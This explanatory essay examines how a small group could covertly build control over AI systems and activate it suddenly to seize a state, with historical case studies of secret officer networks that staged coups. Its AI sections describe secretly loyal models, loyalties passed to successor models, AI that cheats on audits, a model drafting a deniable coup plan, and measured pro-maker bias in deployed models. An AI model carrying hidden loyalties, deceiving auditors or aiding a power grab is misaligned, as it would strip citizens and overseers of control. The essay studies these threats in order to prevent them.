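# Long covert preparation followed by sudden activation in AI-enabled power grabs

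## Coups, gradual capture and what advanced AI changes

A power grab is an attempt by a person or small group to take control of a state, or of an institution of comparable importance, without legitimate authority. In some power grabs, the group does most of the work long before anyone notices. It first builds latent control, which is an unused, undisclosed ability to direct people, machines or services, and activates it years later with a single decision. Conspirators did this with officers and officials before computers existed. They could also do it with artificial intelligence (AI), because an AI system that replaces a soldier or an official would receive unlawful orders in that person's place.

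Most research on power grabs deals with two other patterns, the coup and gradual capture.

### Two familiar patterns

A coup is a quick seizure of the state by members of its own elite, who use force or threaten it. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, compared fourteen earlier studies and settled on a stricter definition. The attempt must be illegal and visible, it must aim to remove the sitting chief executive, and soldiers or other people inside the state must lead it, but nobody has to die. It succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, a threshold Powell and Thyne call somewhat arbitrary. They left out plots and rumours, partly because the press often misses them and governments invent them to justify repression. A conspiracy that spends years in preparation therefore enters their data only when the plotters act.

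Their test also excludes a leader who seizes extra power while in office. In *On Democratic Backsliding*, Bermeo (2016) classifies this separately as an executive coup, in which an elected leader suspends the constitution outright. She counted five in democracies during the 1990s and only one, in Niger, between 2000 and 2013.

A recent attempt took place in South Korea, where President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024. Military commanders sent troops to the National Assembly and the National Election Commission and organised arrest teams for politicians, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). Martial law lasted only hours. Lawmakers broke through a blockade of soldiers and police and voted to repeal it (Kim, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026). Yoon received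 a life sentence for insurrection in February 2026 and appealed. There had been some covert preparation. Secret drone flights into Pyongyang about two months before the declaration were meant to justify it, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026), and an appeal court set his sentence in that separate case at 23 years on 4 December 2026.

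Gradual capture means taking control through many small, mostly visible steps, none of them decisive. The person doing it usually holds office already. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes elected leaders who gradually centralise power and undercut checks and balances. Bermeo calls this executive aggrandizement. In her account, its defining feature is that every change is made by a vote or by the decree of a freely elected official, so the leader can claim a democratic mandate for it. Her cases include Ecuador under President Rafael Correa. Voters endorsed a constitutional assembly in 2007, the assembly sent Congress into permanent recess and took over its lawmaking, and in 2015 the legislature abolished presidential term limits.

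Opponents of a coup know what they face within hours, but those resisting gradual capture have to decide whether to fight over the latest step, and they often disagree. Drawing on sixteen cases, Haggard argues in *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* that incremental abuses are among the main causes of backsliding because they divide and disorient the opposition.

### Why both have needed many people

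In September 2026 a Seoul court sentenced five former commanders to between nine and eighteen years for their part in Yoon's attempt. Yoon could issue a decree alone, but he needed the commanders to move troops, and the commanders needed soldiers willing to keep legislators out of the parliament building.

Even so, the number of active participants can be very small. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, mentions the 60 soldiers who deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and the ten who carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Such a small force needs everyone else to do nothing. Other units stay in barracks because they fear bloodshed, think the outcome is already settled, or do not understand what is happening until it is over. When they do intervene, the attempt usually fails. Senegal's prime minister,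 Mamadou Dia, tried to take power in 1962 but, according to Powell and Thyne, could not win support across the military. In August 2026, young soldiers in Niger took officers hostage at a base in the capital. The presidential guard moved against them with Russian air and ground support, and state television showed dozens of captured men, according to the Associated Press article *Dozens of soldiers killed or arrested after an apparent mutiny* (2026).

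Coup attempts are rare in established democracies. Davidson and colleagues attribute this to soldiers being loyal to democratic institutions and expecting other soldiers to be loyal too. That expectation is a large part of the deterrent, because joining a coup is dangerous if other units refuse.

Gradual capture needs more routine cooperation than a coup does, and for longer. Legislators have to pass the laws and civil servants have to carry them out. Scheppele (2026), in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary’s Democracy?*, observes that under such a government, state offices fill with people who are complicit or at least willing to go along. Voters can still remove the leader as long as elections count. Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party came to power in Hungary in 2010 and lost it in 2026, when a party led by a newcomer, Péter Magyar, won 71 percent of the seats in parliament. The new government has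 since begun dismantling the institutional foundations of Orbán's system, according to *Magyar’s first 100 days in office* (2026), a commentary from OSW, a Warsaw research centre. Scheppele is cautious about how far it will get, because 90 percent of the captured democracies that turned back towards democracy in the past thirty years had another autocratic episode within five years.

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, describes the same dependence in general terms. Heads of state rely on a ruling coalition of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might turn against them. Ordinary people have leverage because rulers need their labour, spending, military service and cooperation with government. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, said in a podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025 that anyone who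 wants to launch a coup or invade a country must find a great many willing people, which sets "a limit on how crazy your project can be". She expects AI to remove that limit.

### The technical terms

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, often billions, rather than on rules that a programmer wrote. During training, a computer runs the model on huge quantities of text or other data and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to bring the outputs closer to what the developer wants. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on an existing model, for instance to make it follow instructions, refuse certain requests or suit a military customer. Developers cannot simply read a model's behaviour off its numbers, so they learn much about how it behaves by testing it.

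An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a programming environment or a robot's controls, to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. A company can run thousands of agents from one model. These agents will tend to respond alike to the same order, whereas human employees can each decide separately whether to obey it.

Each generation of AI models helps developers make the next one by writing code, producing training data and grading the new model's answers. AI research is called automated when AI systems do most of the work of designing and training their successors. Automation could greatly speed up progress, and fewer humans would see how each new model is developed.

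### Three risk factors

Davidson and colleagues argue that sufficiently advanced AI would let a small group, or one person, stage a coup without human supporters. They mean systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. The models that existed in April 2025 fell far short of this.

They estimate how many AI copies a company could run by dividing its computing power by that of a human brain. They use a projection that the largest AI company will have computing power of about 10²³ operations per second by 2030, and estimates for the brain that range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computation as efficiently as the brain does, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies. The range comes entirely from uncertainty about the brain, and they lean towards the upper end. Even a million copies would nearly be enough for their argument,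 since few armies have a million soldiers and human soldiers can't work around the clock.

One of the three risk factors the report identifies is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to a single leader. In one scenario, a military buys robots to replace soldiers as tension with a rival rises. The developer trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first, so some of the robots will carry out an illegal order. The report considers mistakes like this plausible because leaders already have the authority to demand obedient systems, emergencies cut testing short, and correct behaviour is hard to define. In a constitutional crisis, for example, the competing authorities may disagree about what the law is.

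Another is the secret loyalty, a disposition that someone deliberately puts into a model to advance the interests of a person or organisation (its principal) without the knowledge of those who operate, audit or use the model. The third is exclusive access, in which a few people control AI capabilities much stronger than anyone else's. Rising costs could reduce the number of leading developers, and governments might merge those that remain. Within a developer, executives could keep the strongest models for themselves, especially once AI systems had replaced the researchers who needed access to those models. Even a short lead could matter. Davidson estimates a 40 percent chance that, in the four months after AI research becomes fully automated, better software alone brings as much progress as three years did at the recent pace.

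These factors differ in how much they depend on the state using AI. Open and secret loyalties become most dangerous once the government or the armed forces have handed real work to AI, because a loyal system removes the chance that a person will refuse an order only if it has taken over that person's job. But a secret loyalty can be built into a model much earlier, while the model is still inside the company that makes it. Exclusive access does not depend on government adoption, since its holder could use the systems to plan a conventional coup, find weak points in a constitution, or design and build weapons in secret. The exception is hacking the army's robots, which is possible only if the army already has them.

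The factors can also reinforce one another. A chief executive with a research staff of openly obedient AI systems could order them to plant secret loyalties in the next generation of models, and no human employee would need to know.

This whole argument is based on scenarios. The report makes no claim about how many powerful people would want to seize a state, and it says that starting countermeasures early could make the risk very low. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* sorts the danger by who acts (AI developers, soldiers or political leaders) and reaches similar conclusions, but it adds little independent support because it draws largely on the same report.

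The most obvious doubt is that armed forces are cautious buyers and may keep humans in command of most weapons for a long time. Davidson and colleagues reply that a coup does not require a fully automated army, since a few battalions have often been enough. But those battalions won because the rest of the army stood aside, and human soldiers in a half-automated army might not. Davidson and colleagues partly address this by noting that someone who had compromised the military's AI systems could also use them to keep other forces from intervening. How much protection the remaining humans offer would then depend on whether they could still fight, or even communicate, without those systems.

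### Concentration without a coup

Hadshar doubts that a coup is the only outcome worth preparing for. In the interview with Qureshi, she described a country that still holds elections and where nobody seizes power. The parties choose their candidates with the help of AI systems run by large technology companies, and the systems favour candidates who approve of what those companies do. Hardly anyone has a job, so voters back whoever offers the most generous state payments. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment. Qureshi objected that people would never surrender political rights that had taken decades to win. On Hadshar's account, people would keep the vote, but it would lose its force because workers the economy no longer needs could not disrupt anything by striking.

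Hadshar's argument depends on a forecast that AI will eventually do nearly all human work, and she accepts that the result would be far more extreme than anything in history. She also accepts that almost everyone would lose, including some members of today's elite, and that AI tools might help the majority to organise. But she worries that people may not understand what is happening in time, particularly if they depend on biased AI systems to make sense of events. She differs from the coup literature in emphasis. She counts deliberate power grabs among the dangers and expects them to become easier as economic and informational decline sets in. When Qureshi pressed her, she agreed that worlds with powerful people actively trying to take control worried her more.

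Stead and Hobbs define extreme concentration as AI letting one actor or a small group disempower most people in a lasting way that nobody can effectively contest. This definition likewise doesn't mention a coup. They sort the ways of gaining unequal access to AI by speed. A company or country may build a lead gradually, or pull ahead rapidly once its AI starts improving itself. The change may also be instantaneous, as when someone hacks AI systems or assigns them a loyalty.

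A loyalty planted years before its first use does not fit that scale or either of the two older patterns. Research on coups starts with an open move against the government, and research on gradual capture follows steps that the public can mostly see. Neither covers control that a group builds in secret, leaves idle for years and then uses all at once.

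## What counts as hidden preparation followed by sudden use

Four conditions define the pattern:

- Someone accumulates control over time.
- They conceal it from the people who could stop them.
- They leave it largely unused.
- A single decision can turn it into open power.

### What each condition excludes

Davidson and colleagues imagine a president with exclusive access to the most advanced hacking tools. When the legislature opposes him, he breaks into many of the army's AI systems at once, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law. The attack is secret and sudden, but he has no control over those systems until he breaks in, so investigators would find nothing in them beforehand. By contrast, accumulated control exists for months or years before anyone uses it, which is long enough for outsiders to discover it or for its holder to lose it.

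If the definition didn't require concealment, it would also cover a head of state who openly buys robot soldiers that obey him alone. That is dangerous too, but legislators and judges know about it and can object. The concealment can be partial. In *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025), a fictional scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the chief executive of the leading AI company wants to make its models secretly loyal to him and needs a few submissive employees to give him extra access. He tells them he is investigating insider threats, so they know he has the access but not why he wants it.

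This executive keeps using the AI systems he controls. They write his speeches, promote favourable stories about him on social media, sabotage his rivals and lobby the government to merge competing AI projects into his. He could probably stage a military coup through flaws that his AI has hidden in the Pentagon's autonomous weapons, but he never needs to, and he ends up ruling from behind an elected president. This is closer to gradual capture, although he hides the means, because there is no activation. Each use of the AI also gives somebody a chance to notice what it is doing.

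*A research agenda for secret loyalties* (2026) distinguishes models whose loyalty appears only under a narrow trigger, such as a password, from models that look for ways to help their principal in every interaction. The second kind fits the pattern only if it mostly holds back until the principal gives an order. Some earlier activity is unavoidable, since a hidden loyalty has to survive tests and pass to newer models, and a network of officers has to recruit members. This upkeep counts as preparation because it doesn't use the hidden control against the state.

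The last condition is that little remains to be done after the decision. In another scenario from Davidson and colleagues, an AI company comes to own a huge number of factories and robots. When the government tries to split up the company, its chief executive orders the robots to produce an army of tiny drones. He gives only one order, but the drones do not exist yet, and the government may be able to respond while the factories make them. Latent control is different because the soldiers, machines or services are already in place.

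The decision may still fail, because officers can refuse and a model may not behave as its principal expects. AI Futures Project notes that an executive who relies on secretly loyal AI can't inspect its goals either. An AI that was exploiting him and would later turn on him would look much the same as a loyal one.

### Project Prometheus

Davidson and colleagues combine all four conditions in a scenario that begins in 2030. The US government puts advanced AI development and the computing power for it under a single authority called Project Prometheus. Its head, the fictional Dr Nathan Reeves, has very broad powers. Once the project has an AI system that can improve itself, he gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him.

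As the project approaches superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), Reeves begins to fear that Pentagon officials will turn it into a weapon. His AI adviser, which nobody else can use, suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. He gives the order, and each generation of AI builds the loyalty into the next. Outside testers find nothing because the project's technology is far ahead of theirs. The armed forces then deploy drones, tanks and communication networks that are all loyal to Reeves. When the president later moves to escalate a conflict with another country, Reeves sends combat robots to surround the White House. The generals cannot countermand his order, and he declares himself head of state.

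Reeves starts gaining control the day he is appointed, but at first he does so openly. The government gave him his authority, and the researchers know that he is replacing them. Hidden preparation begins when he orders that the AI systems be made loyal to him. This gains him little at first, because he already commands every AI system in the project. He acquires latent control over the state only when the armed forces deploy his systems, which other people decide to do for their own reasons. Activation is the order to surround the White House, and the president's escalation is only the occasion for it.

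Military testing therefore comes late, and Davidson and colleagues warn that the crucial time to prevent a secret loyalty may be long before the armed forces buy any AI systems. They expect the first secret loyalty to be the hardest to insert, because other AI models might detect and oppose it. After that, systems that are already loyal would help pass the loyalty on to others.

The scenario is only an illustration, and Reeves succeeds because it leaves out most of the obstacles. No outside body can match the project's expertise, few if any human researchers remain to notice the change, and all the military systems that matter come from the same source. With an independent supplier or a capable auditor, Reeves could still prepare in secret, but he would be much less sure of reaching the White House.

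### Hard cases

An openly held emergency power is clearly not latent control. A constitution may let a president declare an emergency with one signature, and the power may go unused for decades, but courts and legislators know about it and can prepare for its abuse. If the president secretly arranged for troops to obey orders that went beyond the law, that arrangement would be latent control. A hidden pretext is not enough. The drone flights that preceded martial law in South Korea were secret, but they gave President Yoon no control over soldiers.

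A software company might be able to paralyse a ministry by switching off its service, but have no plan to do so. Its power over the ministry may have grown for years as the ministry moved more work onto its systems, and it could use that power with one decision. If the ministry understands its position, though, the company is hiding nothing. This is provider dependence, in which an institution cannot replace a supplier within the time a crisis would allow. The company would meet the definition if it learned that the ministry's backup arrangements would not work and kept quiet to preserve its power, even if it had no plan to use it.

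An executive might also discover that a model favours the company, or the executive personally, although nobody trained it to. Something similar happened with Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. According to a July 2025 xAI statement quoted by Willison (2025), when users asked the model for its opinion, it searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. It did this after reasoning that an AI has no opinions and that xAI had made it. xAI changed the model's instructions and published the details.

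Other models may have subtler tendencies of this kind. For *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were disproportionately gentle about their own makers' controversies, but the study found no such effect for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias, the effect ranged from 0.04 for OpenAI to 0.15 for xAI. The experiment could not show whether the companies had intended the bias, had caused it by accident, or whether the models had developed the goal on their own. It did show that such a bias can go unnoticed in normal conversations and become apparent only when many answers are compared statistically. But playing down bad news is very different from obeying an order to seize a government, and a bias that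 affects everyday answers is already in use.

Until the executive finds the loyalty, nobody has latent control, because nobody knows there is anything to use. An executive who reports it, as xAI did, conceals nothing, but one who stays silent while customers install the model more widely is secretly accumulating control, provided the model would follow the executive's orders. Definitions of a secret loyalty differ on this case. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* requires that someone caused the loyalty intentionally, so under its definition the silent executive would have latent control without a secret loyalty. The abstract of *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) requires only that the model advance a specific actor's interests and that nobody has told its operators, auditors or users.

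Another difficult case is a network that officers form to help one another win promotion and later use for a coup. For years they accumulate posts, hide their membership, and use the network constantly, but for their careers rather than against the government. At first, no single decision could turn the network into open power, because members who joined for promotion might refuse to risk their lives. The network meets the definition once enough members would obey an order to act. The earlier years then count as preparation, even if no member had a coup in mind at the time.

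Military AI systems could reach that point without anyone noticing. Davidson and colleagues think armed forces are unlikely to deploy systems trained specifically for a coup. They think it more likely that the systems will have no training on coups but will turn out to obey orders even during one. A leader might not know in advance what the systems would do, and an attempt would be much less risky for him if he could find out reliably.

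### Does the plotter need a plan from the start?

One reason to require an original plan is that most hidden capacity is innocent. Companies keep commercial secrets, armies keep military ones, and ambitious people help their friends. If a later change of mind were enough, almost anyone with undisclosed influence could look like a potential conspirator. A plan distinguishes plotters from everyone else, and it is a large part of what people blame them for, whether or not the law requires one. If the definition requires a plan, prevention would consist mainly of finding plotters through vetting, informants and investigations.

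One difficulty is that people may acquire the means to seize power before they intend to seize it. Davidson and colleagues think a future coup leader will most plausibly begin by seeking much more moderate power. The leader may even act out of a belief that leaving power to others would end in catastrophe. At first, Reeves fears what the Pentagon will do. The executive in the AI Futures Project scenario fears that the government will push him aside, so he orders the secret loyalty at once and puts off deciding "whether and how to use" it. An investigator who read his messages that month would find a plot to subvert the company's AI, but no plan to take over the country.

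Many potential plotters may be opportunists who would act only if they found they could. Davidson and colleagues describe a leader who doesn't consider a coup until an AI model without safeguards points out that seizing power would best serve his aims and drafts a plan he could plausibly deny. Looking for intent would come too late in his case, so they recommend denying people the capacity for a coup. No individual should control enough military AI to stage one, and orders should pass through several officials or need the approval of several senior ones, possibly with a judicial veto. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever applied the same reasoning to companies. In an email made public through the lawsuit between Musk and Sam Altman and quoted by AI Futures Project, he argued against any structure in which someone "could become a dictator" simply by choosing to.

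Such rules also bind the many people who would never attempt a coup, and Davidson and colleagues accept that overly cautious rules could greatly reduce productivity. They give no data on how many potential plotters are opportunists. A determined plotter might remove or work around the safeguards, so investigators would still have to look for plans.

The four conditions best fit a position between the two. Somebody must know about the control and choose to hide it, but the plotter does not have to intend to seize power from the start. This excludes the software company whose customer understands its dependence, and the executive who is unaware of the model's loyalty. It includes Reeves even if he meant the loyalty as protection against the Pentagon, because nobody else could have held him to that purpose.

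### Is unused control already power?

Hobbes treated power as something a person has before using it. In Part I of *Leviathan* (1651), he defined a man's power as his "present means, to obtain some future apparent Good". Neorepublican philosophers take a similar view of domination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that one person dominates another by having discretionary power to interfere with the other's choices, even without ever using it. On this view, a slaveholder who chooses to leave enslaved people alone still dominates them. Other theorists disagree, and the encyclopedia lists as an open question whether having power is enough for domination or whether someone has to exercise or abuse it.

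If the neorepublicans are right, Reeves dominates the country as soon as its armed forces depend on his systems, however good his intentions. On their view, the software company also dominates the ministry, so depending on a provider is a problem even when there is no plot.

Unused control affects people's behaviour only if they suspect that it exists. Hobbes observed that a reputation for a quality that makes a man feared is itself power, because it brings him the help and service of others. *Freedom*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), discusses an example that the philosopher Philip Pettit drew from Mary Wollstonecraft, in which wives ingratiate themselves with husbands who have legal authority over them, so that the husbands never feel inclined to interfere. Officials who suspected, even wrongly, that someone controlled the army's robots might likewise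 avoid offending that person, who would get his way without giving an order.

But suspicious officials can also order an audit, change suppliers or withdraw the robots. In the AI Futures Project scenario, rival executives suspect a hidden loyalty and win permission to examine the company's AI with their own. The plot survives only because the AI cheats on the tests, and the government then attributes the suspicions to envy. Someone whose latent control is unsuspected can use it later but gets no deference now. Letting rumours spread may give him influence at once, but he is then using the control gradually and may lose it before he can activate it.

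## Secret officer networks that waited years before a coup

Between 1952 and 1979, secret groups of army officers took power in Egypt, Syria, Libya and South Korea after preparing for three to sixteen years. Each began with a handful of friends and made its decisive move in a single night. The groups differed in how much control they had built up by then and how much the authorities already knew.

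### Recruiting and placing members

Any officer a plotter approaches may report him, so the founders started with men whose opinions they had known for years. In Libya, Muammar Gaddafi recruited Mustafa Kharoubi, his classmate in the town of Sabha in 1961; Umar Muhayshi, reportedly a childhood friend; and Bashir Hawadi, a member of the political study group that Gaddafi formed at the military academy in Benghazi. All three later sat on the twelve-man council that ruled the country.

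South Korea's network, Hanahoe ("Group of One"), grew out of a circle of five friends formed in 1951, which included two future presidents, Chun Doo-hwan and Roh Tae-woo. The circle had seven members by 1958 and became Hanahoe in 1963. It then recruited three or four men from each new class of the Korea Military Academy, mostly from the south-eastern region of Gyeongsang. Classmates tend to rise through an army together, so a group that recruits from every class should eventually have members at every rank.

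Shared experience or politics could serve the same purpose. Many of Egypt's Free Officers had fought in Palestine in 1948 and blamed King Farouk's government for the defeat. The Syrian founders belonged to the Baath, an Arab nationalist and socialist party, and were serving in Cairo while Egypt and Syria were briefly one state.

The Free Officers worked in small cells, so an informer could name only a few other members. Oaths were also common. Khaled Mohieddin, a founder of the Egyptian group, recalled swearing loyalty on a Koran and a pistol when he had earlier joined the Muslim Brotherhood's secret wing. Hanahoe's recruits swore to obey the group. An oath could not stop a member from leaving, but taking it gave him something to hide as well.

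Members are most useful in a few posts. Troops stationed far from the capital arrive too late, so a network wants command of units nearby. It also wants control of communications and military intelligence. *Institutionalising Civilian Control of the Military in New Democracies* (Kuehn, 2016) describes how Hanahoe's members received favoured promotions to the presidential secretariat, the intelligence services and elite combat units. Competition for posts above colonel was fierce, so membership was valuable even to officers with no interest in politics. Intelligence posts were also useful to the network because the officers who held them were responsible for detecting conspiracies.

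Members of a secret network have to look loyal until they act. The Free Officers obeyed the king's orders while planning to remove him. Hanahoe's members hardly had to pretend, because they really did serve the president for most of the group's existence.

### Egypt, Syria and Libya

Five officers formed the first cell of the Free Officers in the summer of 1949, and Gamal Abdel Nasser became the group's leader in 1950. The prime minister had personally questioned him in May 1949 about suspected links to the Muslim Brotherhood, then let him go. The palace knew from the group's leaflets that a secret organisation existed, but not who belonged to it. Around the start of 1952 the officers took a considerable risk when they defied the king's wishes and backed Mohamed Naguib, a popular general, who won the presidency of the Officers' Club in Cairo.

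Farouk dissolved the club's board that July. The Free Officers heard that he had some of their names, and they brought forward a coup they had planned for August. About a hundred officers took part on the night of 22 July. The palace had learned of the plot that evening, but Lieutenant Colonel Youssef Seddik, who had set out an hour early by mistake, captured the army's senior commanders while they were meeting to stop it. The Free Officers held Cairo by morning, and the king abdicated on 26 July.

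Syria's Military Committee lost most of its strength in the army while it waited. Its five founders included Muhammad Umran, Salah Jadid and Hafez al-Assad, who later ruled the country for three decades. Accounts of when it was founded range from February 1958 to 1960. When Syria broke away from Egypt in 1961, the new government dismissed the committee's leading members from the army. They took part in a failed uprising in the spring of 1962. After that, they still had friends in the army but commanded few troops themselves.

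The committee found troops by allying with Colonel Ziad al-Hariri, who was not a Baathist. He commanded the front facing Israel and had learned that the government meant to send him abroad as a military attaché. In February 1963 Baathist officers seized power in neighbouring Iraq, which encouraged the Syrians to try. Military intelligence discovered where the plotters were meeting, but this delayed them by only a day. Hariri's units entered Damascus on the morning of 8 March and met little resistance. He became chief of staff, but four months later the committee pushed him out and gave the post to Jadid. Of the four networks, this one fits the definition of latent control least well, because a man who had joined late commanded much of the force it used.

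Gaddafi's Free Unionist Officers formed in 1964, when most of the members were cadets or had just been commissioned. They were still junior officers five years later, when Gaddafi was 27. Like him, many of the others served in the Signal Corps. The king's intelligence services had noticed his political activity but ignored him because they thought a man from a poor family posed little threat.

In the summer of 1969 King Idris was abroad and about to hand power to his heir, and senior officers were rumoured to be planning their own coup. Gaddafi's group moved first, on 1 September, with about 70 men, and took Benghazi in roughly two hours. Seventy men could not have defeated the rest of the army or the Cyrenaican Defence Force, a separate force that the king maintained partly as protection against the army. But the Defence Force did not fight, and the rest of the army rallied to Gaddafi's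 group over the next few days without a fight.

### One night in Seoul

South Korea's intelligence chief assassinated President Park Chung-hee on 26 October 1979. Chun Doo-hwan, who headed the military intelligence agency, the Defense Security Command, took charge of the investigation. The army's chief of staff, Jeong Seung-hwa, wanted to break up the group around Chun. The plotters rebelled after learning that Chun was about to receive a field command, according to Breen's *Century General Chun Doo-hwan took power in a coup* (2010). On the evening of 12 December, Chun's men seized Jeong without the new president's authorisation, on the pretext that Jeong had been involved in the assassination.

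Jang Tae-wan, commander of the capital garrison, was the officer who should have stopped them. Asia Economy's *Woo Kyung-yoon, who expressed frustration over Seung-hwa Jeong's failed promotion* recounts that several of his colonels were missing that night, which he attributed to Hanahoe. His military police commander was also missing, so Jang put the deputy, Lieutenant Colonel Shin Yoon-hee, in command and sent him to find out what had happened to Jeong. Shin arrested Jang before the night was over. According to Asia Economy, Shin later turned out to be a Hanahoe member who led the rebels inside the garrison.

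Colonel Choi Se-chang, a special forces brigade commander, attacked his own headquarters on Chun's orders to arrest his superior, Jeong Byeong-ju. According to Asia Economy's *Park Jong-gyu abandoned Kim Orang, who collapsed bleeding*, another colonel, Yoon Heung-gi, was leading a battalion out of his base at the time. After repeated calls telling him to turn back, he radioed Jeong for orders, got no answer, and recalled his men. The deputy chief of staff had proposed that neither side deploy troops. A few Hanahoe members in the right posts could leave loyal officers without orders, so the group did not need most of the army to join it.

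By morning the rebels occupied the defence ministry and army headquarters. Chun now controlled the army but not the state, which he took with a second coup in May 1980. He became president in August. Hanahoe's latent control was therefore narrower than its reputation suggests. It let Chun take over the chain of command with one decision, but gaining the presidency took another eight months and a massacre of protesters in the city of Gwangju.

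| | Free Officers (Egypt) | Military Committee (Syria) | Free Unionist Officers (Libya) | Hanahoe (South Korea) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 1949 | 1958 to 1960, depending on the account | 1964 | 1963, from a circle dating to 1951 |
| Size | About 100 officers in the coup | Five founders, plus later members and allies | About 70 men in the coup | Three or four from each academy class; total uncertain |
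| Years in hiding | 3 | 3 to 5 | 5 | 16 |
| Key posts | Middle-ranking posts in infantry, armour and artillery | Few after 1961; an ally commanded the Israeli front | Junior posts, many in the Signal Corps | Military intelligence, capital garrison, special forces |
| What the authorities knew | That a group existed, and finally some names | The leaders' politics, and at the end their meeting place | Gaddafi's political activity, which they ignored | The president knew of the group and tolerated it |
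| What prompted the move | Fear of arrest | Hariri's transfer; the coup in Iraq | The king's absence and planned handover; rumours of a rival coup | Chun's transfer |
| Time taken | One night; the king abdicated three days later | One night | About two hours in Benghazi, days elsewhere | One night for the army, eight months for the presidency |

In Egypt, Syria and South Korea, the plotters acted when they did because the authorities had begun to move against them. Egypt's King Farouk was preparing to act on a list of names. The Syrian and South Korean governments had chosen to transfer the officers, which gave them both a reason and the time to rebel.

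### Portugal needed only months

Portugal's Armed Forces Movement overthrew a 48-year-old dictatorship on 25 April 1974, less than eight months after its first meetings. Most of its members were captains. Two decrees in the summer of 1973 had allowed wartime conscripts to overtake career officers in seniority, and many officers were also tired of fighting colonial wars in Angola, Mozambique and Guinea-Bissau.

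This shared grievance replaced the years of friendship that the other networks relied on. An organiser could assume that almost any career captain was angry about the decrees, and could sound him out about this professional complaint before mentioning a coup. Captains already commanded companies, so the movement did not have to wait for promotions.

The Portuguese officers' conspiracy was never well hidden, because hundreds of officers were involved. The government posted one of the conspiracy's coordinators to the Azores, and Otelo Saraiva de Carvalho took over the planning. In March 1974 a regiment from the town of Caldas da Rainha marched on Lisbon too early, and the authorities arrested about 200 men. The others went ahead. At 22:55 on 24 April a radio station played the song that was the first signal, and the government surrendered the following evening.

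A military conspiracy therefore does not require long concealment. Concealment matters more to a small group whose aims the rest of the army does not share, or whose members do not yet hold the posts they need. Even then, waiting does not always get them those posts. After five years the Libyans had more members but were still junior officers, and the Syrians were in a weaker position than before. Only Hanahoe's members rose steadily in rank, with a president's help.

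### Why discovery did not end Hanahoe

An investigation nearly destroyed Hanahoe in 1973. Park ordered the arrest of Major General Yun Pil-yong, commander of the capital garrison and a patron of the group, who had reportedly said that the ageing president should make way for a successor. The army's security command, under Kang Chang-sung, investigated Yun's associates and uncovered the society. A court martial jailed Yun and several other officers, and the army discharged more, but Chun and Roh kept their careers. Within months Park moved Kang to another post.

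Exposure means discovery by someone able to act against latent control before its activation. Park was able to act against Hanahoe, but he had little reason to destroy it because it was one of his main instruments for controlling everyone else. The historical study *Changes in Military Rule* says that he let a select group of senior officers accumulate power as long as they were loyal to him, and that Hanahoe grew with his "tacit permission". Kuehn says that Park founded it himself to secure his personal control of the army, although other accounts credit Chun. In either case, Park acted in 1973 to punish one general's apparent disloyalty.

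The people who had a reason to stop Hanahoe knew much less. Other officers and well-informed civilians suspected that a fraternity existed, but Kuehn reports that its existence remained a closely guarded secret. Officers who had lost promotions to its members had no list of names to complain about, and opposition politicians had no say in military appointments. The investigators who had the evidence answered to Park.

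The network's structure probably also helped it survive. The army could jail a patron and discharge some of his followers without affecting the members in other classes, who still owed one another favours. By 1979 Chun was running the successor to the command that had investigated Hanahoe six years earlier.

Park's motives have to be inferred from what he tolerated, but his mistake is clearer. He judged Hanahoe by its loyalty to him, and that loyalty did not protect his successor. While he lived, the network looked like a safeguard against coups. After he died, its members kept their posts and their ties to one another but had no superior they felt bound to obey.

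### The purge of 1993

After 1980 Hanahoe's members openly ran the government and the army, but the society itself stayed secret. It survived the return of democratic elections in 1987 because Roh, a member, won the first one and relied on the network to keep the army loyal. Kuehn argues that Roh could not easily have broken it even if he had wanted to. He would have needed a bargain with the officers outside it, and Hanahoe held every major command and intelligence agency from which he might have organised one. Roh ordered military intelligence to stop spying on civilians, but it kept at least 1,300 politicians, academics, reporters and others under surveillance. The Middle East Institute, by contrast, credits his half-military, half-civilian presidency with a slow but stable transition to full civilian rule.

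In the autumn of 1992 an anonymous officer tipped off Yu Yong-won, a journalist at the magazine *Monthly Chosun*, who published a list of members of a secret fraternity of army officers. The army's leaders denied that the fraternity existed. In February 1993 Kim Young-sam became South Korea's first civilian president in three decades. He chose a defence minister from outside the group. That spring another officer made a second list public.

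Kuehn considers the second list decisive. Kim had held back for about two months because he feared that the whole army might defend Hanahoe. The list showed him that Hanahoe was a small clique and that the large majority were "powerless officers" whose careers had suffered. These officers stood to gain from a purge, and because the list had come from inside the army, Kim could infer that many of them would welcome one.

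The dates do not quite fit this account. Asia Economy's *Targeting Hanahoe Immediately After 1993 Presidential Inauguration* reports that Kim dismissed the army chief of staff and the head of military intelligence on 8 March, eleven days after taking office. If so, a list that appeared later in the spring cannot have prompted him to begin, though it may have led him to go much further. The 1992 list was already public by then.

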